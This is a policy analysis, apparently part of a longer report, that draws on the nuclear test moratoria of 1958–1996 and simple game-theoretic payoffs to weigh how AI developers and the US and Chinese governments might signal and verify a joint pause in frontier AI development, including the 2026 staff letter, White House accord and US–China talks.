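Small steps reduce a side's loss if it misjudges its rival. In the earlier example where each side loses 200 in a disaster, a side that stops while its rival races gets −29, which is 9 less than if both race. If it could divide the pause into ten equal steps and give up after the first, it would lose only about 0.9. But a rival that plans to race can also match the small steps, then race once a concession is large enough to be worth exploiting.

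The laboratory experiments that the psychologist Svenn Lindskold reviewed in 1978 mostly supported Osgood. People playing a prisoner's dilemma cooperated more with opponents who announced cooperative moves and then made them. However, the players had very little at stake and could see every move.

### Why an expensive signal is easier to believe

A costly signal is an action that a bluffer would lose too much by taking. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd explains how countries that want to cooperate can use such signals to distinguish themselves from countries that want to exploit cooperation.

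With the same payoffs, a developer that puts the loss from disaster at 200 gains 20 by turning a race into a joint stop, because its payoff rises from −20 to 0. A developer that puts the loss at 50 would rather trick its rival into stopping and then race alone, which raises its payoff from −5 to 4, a gain of 9. Suppose an early pause would persuade the rival to stop. If pausing lowers a developer's payoff by 5, both kinds of developer would pause, so the rival couldn't tell which kind it faced. If pausing lowers the payoff by 15, only the developer that really wants a joint stop would pause.

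Even a sincere developer will not give up 15 if the rival probably won't respond. With a 10% chance of a response, the two gains fall to 2 and 0.9, so a sincere developer should give up no more than 2. If the rival matches that first pause and the chance of a further response rises to 50%, the developer can give up as much as 10. This is a good reason to start with a small pause and take larger steps as trust grows.

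The rival must also be able to see what the other side gives up by pausing. When OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026, outsiders could only guess how much each had given up.

### What would end the pause

A pause that ends on a fixed date is easy to understand and gives negotiators a deadline. But it gives a rival little reason to stop too, since the rival can race until then. A pause that ends if the rival does not match it gives the rival a reason to stop. A pause that may end without notice leaves even a rival that has stopped unsure whether to prepare for a restart.

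A conditional pause can lead a rival to stop even if that rival would exploit an unconditional pause. Suppose a rival counts a disaster as a loss of 50. If the other side stays stopped whatever happens, the rival gets 4 by racing and 0 by stopping, so it races. If the other side would quickly resume in response, racing gets the rival −5. Stopping gets it 0 if the other side keeps its promise to stay stopped and −14 if the other side resumes anyway. The rival should stop if it is at least 64% sure that the other side will keep its promise.

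The rival needs more confidence in the other side's promise if it doubts the threat. With a 30% chance that the other side would stay stopped even if the rival raced, the confidence needed rises to 84%. If that chance is above about 56%, the rival will race however much it trusts the promise.

### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

Governments tried all these kinds of pause on nuclear testing:

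| Pause | What could end it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| **United States, Britain and Soviet Union, 1958–59** | A date, with possible renewal | All three stopped |
| **The same countries, 1960–61** | A decision by any of them | The Soviet Union resumed at two days' notice |
| **United States, June 1963** | An atmospheric test by another country | A treaty followed within eight weeks |
| **Soviet Union, 1985–87** | A date, or American refusal to join | The United States kept testing |
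| **Soviet Union, France and United States, 1991–92** | Dates, with conditions added later | A test ban treaty followed in 1996 |

On 22 August 1958 Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October, when talks on a test ban would begin in Geneva, and to renew the halt if the talks went well. The United States then hurried through 37 tests in the seven weeks before the deadline, according to the Department of Energy's official list. The Soviet Union tested twice in the first days of November. Eisenhower said this released the United States from its offer, but he kept to the halt.

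The American commitment expired at the end of 1959, before a treaty had been reached. In a statement on 29 December, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to announce any resumption in advance. The Soviet government had already pledged not to test unless the Western powers tested first. France, which was not part of the talks, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

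The Soviet government announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and it held the first test on 1 September. More than 50 others followed in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The government blamed the French tests and the crisis over Berlin. But the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the bombs, recalls in his memoirs that Khrushchev had told the weapons scientists of his decision in July, seven weeks before the announcement.

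The Soviet Union had to hide only its preparations for testing, which the moratorium did not forbid. The United States resumed underground tests on 15 September but did not begin a new atmospheric series until 25 April 1962, partly because Kennedy was reluctant and partly because its laboratories were not ready. In a televised address in March 1962, Kennedy promised "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium" and said that a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for experiments that might never take place.

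AI developers could use a pause to prepare for a restart. If each side needs 60 days to restart, a side that prepares in secret and then gives ten days' notice gains a 50-day head start. A pause agreement would therefore have to cover some preparations, or require notice at least as long as a restart takes.

The moratorium also left room for argument about what counted as a test. While it was in force, scientists at Los Alamos secretly carried out 35 experiments that released nuclear energy equivalent to less than half a pound of TNT. The laboratory's report *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987) describes them. A pause on large training runs would start similar arguments about whether small ones were covered.

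### Kennedy's conditional halt

In a speech at American University on 10 June 1963, Kennedy said that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not, and would not be the first to resume. He called this "no substitute for a formal binding treaty" and announced that talks would open in Moscow. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty on 5 August.

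In *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated these months as a test of ideas like Osgood's. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and the Soviet government stopped jamming the Voice of America. Ten days after the speech, the two countries agreed to set up a hotline between their capitals. In October Kennedy approved sales of American wheat to the Soviet Union.

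The halt probably helped, but it was only one of several causes. The governments had arranged the Moscow talks before Kennedy spoke, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both of them the previous October. Both had also just finished very large test series, so they gave up little by stopping. In September 1961 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had offered an atmospheric ban without inspectors, and Khrushchev had refused it.

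The treaty covered tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. It left out underground tests, because small ones looked like earthquakes and the two sides could not agree on inspections. The United States wanted seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. Both countries moved their tests underground. By the Department of Energy's count, about two-thirds of the 1,054 American tests took place after 1963.

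An AI agreement covering only the largest training runs would be easier to verify than one covering all research, but developers might put more effort into whatever it left out. The 1963 treaty still greatly reduced radioactive fallout, because fallout came mainly from the tests it banned. A limit on large training runs would reduce the danger as effectively only if those runs were its main source.

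### A pause that the other side did not match

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear testing on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He said the halt would last until the end of the year, and longer if the United States joined. President Reagan's administration refused, saying that the Soviet Union had just completed its own series, that a ban would be hard to verify, and that the United States needed tests for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. Instead, it invited Soviet experts to measure an American test in Nevada.

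Gorbachev extended the pause several times, while the United States carried out more than 20 tests. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987. Each extension meant forgoing more tests, which made the pause better evidence that Gorbachev was sincere. But each also weakened the threat to resume, because American officials had seen that the Soviet Union would hold back even if the United States kept testing.

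Greater trust might not have changed Reagan's answer, since his administration wanted to keep testing even if the Soviet Union stopped. In Kydd's account, later and larger concessions, including the withdrawal from Afghanistan and large cuts in Soviet forces in Europe, convinced the West that Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy.

Verification did improve. In 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences let American seismologists working with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, install instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. In 1988 the two governments measured explosions at each other's sites, and in 1990 they agreed on inspection rules for two treaties they had signed in the 1970s. A developer whose rivals did not join its pause might likewise use the time to try out power meters or outside inspections.

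### From moratoria to the 1996 treaty

Gorbachev began another one-year halt to nuclear testing in October 1991, and France stopped testing the following April. Congress then passed a nine-month halt to US testing. President George H. W. Bush opposed it but signed it into law in October 1992 as part of a spending bill. The law allowed up to 15 more tests after the halt and banned testing from October 1996 unless another country tested.

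President Clinton extended the American halt in July 1993 on the condition that no other country tested. China tested that October, but Clinton continued the halt. France resumed testing and carried out six tests in 1995 and 1996, and China tested until July 1996. In September 1996 the UN General Assembly adopted a treaty banning all nuclear tests.

If the United States had treated the Chinese test as the end of the pause, it might have lost the treaty over a violation that hardly affected its security. Clinton could be patient because the Cold War was over and the American arsenal was far larger than China's. The pauses of the 1990s therefore followed an improvement in relations more than they caused one. They were also easier to keep than the treaty was to complete. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and by 2025 it had not entered into force.

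### Where the comparison with AI fails

The most important difference between nuclear testing and AI is how much the side that trusts too much could lose. The Soviet Union gained technical knowledge from its 1961 tests, but the United States could still destroy it in a war. If a secret sprint in AI led quickly to superintelligence, the side that had kept to the pause might never recover. The history of nuclear testing is more reassuring for anyone who expects AI progress to remain gradual.

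Training runs are also harder to detect than nuclear tests. Distant instruments can pick up a large nuclear explosion within minutes, but a training run may continue for months in a data center that also serves customers. Developers can improve a model a little every day, whereas a nuclear test is a single event. Governments owned the weapons laboratories, which, unlike AI companies, did not have to earn money from customers or answer to shareholders.

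Restraint is easier in one respect for AI developers than it was for countries testing bombs. Those countries did not expect a successful test to destroy them. If developers believe that building a more capable model could cause a disaster for everyone, including themselves, they have an additional reason to stop.

### The staff letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, employees of AI companies published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". All of its 1,134 original signatories worked for companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Amodei was one of them. Within days the letter had 1,324 signatories, and the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence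 had signed.

The letter asked the US government to help build tools that could slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI endorsed the aim. Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

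The letter was a weak signal of willingness to stop. Signers gave up little, especially if their employers agreed with it, and nobody had to slow down. It was more useful as preparation. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that companies and governments that have not prepared will be unable to coordinate when they need to, or will have to use much worse methods.

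The history of nuclear testing supports him. In the summer of 1958, before the moratorium began, scientists from both blocs spent seven weeks in Geneva designing a detection network of about 170 stations on land and ten on ships. Their governments never agreed to build it. Three years later, the United States had a moratorium without inspections and no treaty to replace it.

### The White House accord

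On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six leaders were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The leaders of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

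The text is one page long and sets out four layers of control, which IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes in detail:

- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, covering cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that its models do not hack other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work.
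- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also promise to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord has no legal force, though it says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* notes that the companies were already doing, or had promised to do, some of what it requires. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks described it as the companies "accepting responsibility".

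None of the four layers limits how capable a model may become or specifies when a company should stop. Under the accord, auditors report to each company's own board, but a competitor deciding whether to match a pause would need to know the auditors' findings. Signing required little change, so it did not show which companies would accept a real sacrifice.

The regular meetings may matter more. Mint reported that when Altman backed Pachocki's proposal for common capability limits in November, he connected it to the companies' promise under the accord to develop shared standards. The accord therefore gives developers somewhere to negotiate a joint pause, but it doesn't give them a reason to agree to one. They would also want the government's approval, since competitors that agree to hold back products may break antitrust law.

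### What the United States and China have agreed

Trump and Xi have met three times in 2026. In Beijing in May, they agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session took place during trade talks in September. At the end of Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), which also reports faster work on military crisis communications.

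Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi and President Biden had reached a narrower understanding in 2024 that humans would keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons.

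The US and Chinese governments have not announced any limits on training or any inspections. In Shenzhen, Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). On the same occasion, Trump opposed global rules that might hold the technology back, EconoTimes reported (*Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). In September he had explained his reluctance to cooperate more with China by saying, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading."

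Xi's position is easier to take for a country that is behind in AI, because a joint slowdown would restrain the leading country more. Neither man's statements are strong evidence of what he would do if the other offered a pause.

The incident channel resembles the 1963 hotline, but that hotline only had to carry messages between leaders in a crisis that both could recognise, whereas an AI channel needs a definition of a serious incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the public statements leave out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert. A government may also be reluctant to report an accident that reveals how capable its models are. Reporting it anyway would be a fairly credible signal of good faith, because the government would be giving up sensitive information, and its rival could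 reciprocate.

Because the AI dialogue began within the trade talks, a trade dispute could interrupt it. After the May summit, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said that discussing chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States announced its new limits on remote access to chips, and China threatened countermeasures. The leaders still met.

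### Is a conditional pause workable between rivals?

In an article for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Muhammad Amir doubts that chip controls could enforce a pause and thinks that rivalry also prevents states from agreeing on one. He addresses the most careful version of the proposal, a slowdown that covers only the most capable systems, begins at agreed levels of risk and includes verification. States associate AI with survival and military advantage, he argues, so each would have to give something up now while suspecting that its rival had not. He asks whether Washington would accept a freeze it could not confirm, and whether Beijing would stop while American companies were ahead.

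Amir prefers restraints that benefit a country whatever its rival does. His two main examples are human control over lethal force and better crisis communication, which are close to what Trump and Xi have agreed. He hopes that keeping such promises will build a record of trust and allow deeper cooperation. Osgood's plan was similar, although its steps were supposed to involve some risk.

Human control over weapons may depend on trust more than Amir allows. A military that expects its enemy's automated weapons to react faster than people can has a reason to remove human control from its own. Outsiders would find this about as hard to detect as a secret training run. Crisis communication fits his argument better because neither side wants to start a war by mistake.

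Roussel and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about a pause. If leaders think losing control of a superintelligence would be bad enough, stopping is in their own interest and doesn't require them to be generous or even friendly. In the part of the model they call "Trust", which is a stag hunt, diplomacy and credible signals decide the outcome.

Under their formulas, a promise to share the benefits also lowers how harmful a disaster must be for states to pause. If the loser of a safe race still gets 30% of what the winner gets, the harm needed for two equally matched states to keep a joint pause falls from 1.6 times the value of winning to 0.8 times. The harm needed for one of them to pause alone falls from 8.9 times to 5.9 times. If the loser gets 70%, a joint pause is stable however mild the disaster, and the harm needed for one state to pause alone falls to 2.0 times. A believable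 promise to share AI's benefits might therefore help a pause as much as convincing the rival that AI is dangerous.

Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders increasingly see AI as dangerous, citing expert statements, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the new government safety institutes. Much of this evidence concerns Western researchers and the American public, so it is little help in judging how Trump or Xi weighs a disaster against losing the race. Trump's statements in 2026 suggest that he worries more about losing. The model also leaves out the sequence of offers and responses by which one side's pause might win over a doubtful rival.

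Amir disagrees with Roussel and colleagues more about the facts than about the logic. Amir's objection is strongest if a pause cannot be verified and losing the race would be ruinous. Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge that poor verification could make a moratorium unworkable even if it is in each state's interest. After the Cuban missile crisis convinced Kennedy and Khrushchev that they were both in danger, they overcame a similar problem by banning only the nuclear tests that each could detect from outside the other's territory.

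Washington and Beijing could begin with something smaller than a pause. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Following Osgood, either could announce that his country will report every training run above a certain size for three months and let the other side check a few of the reports. It would continue after that only if the other side did the same. Because such an offer would give away some information about the country's AI programme, it would be more convincing than another statement in favour of human control.
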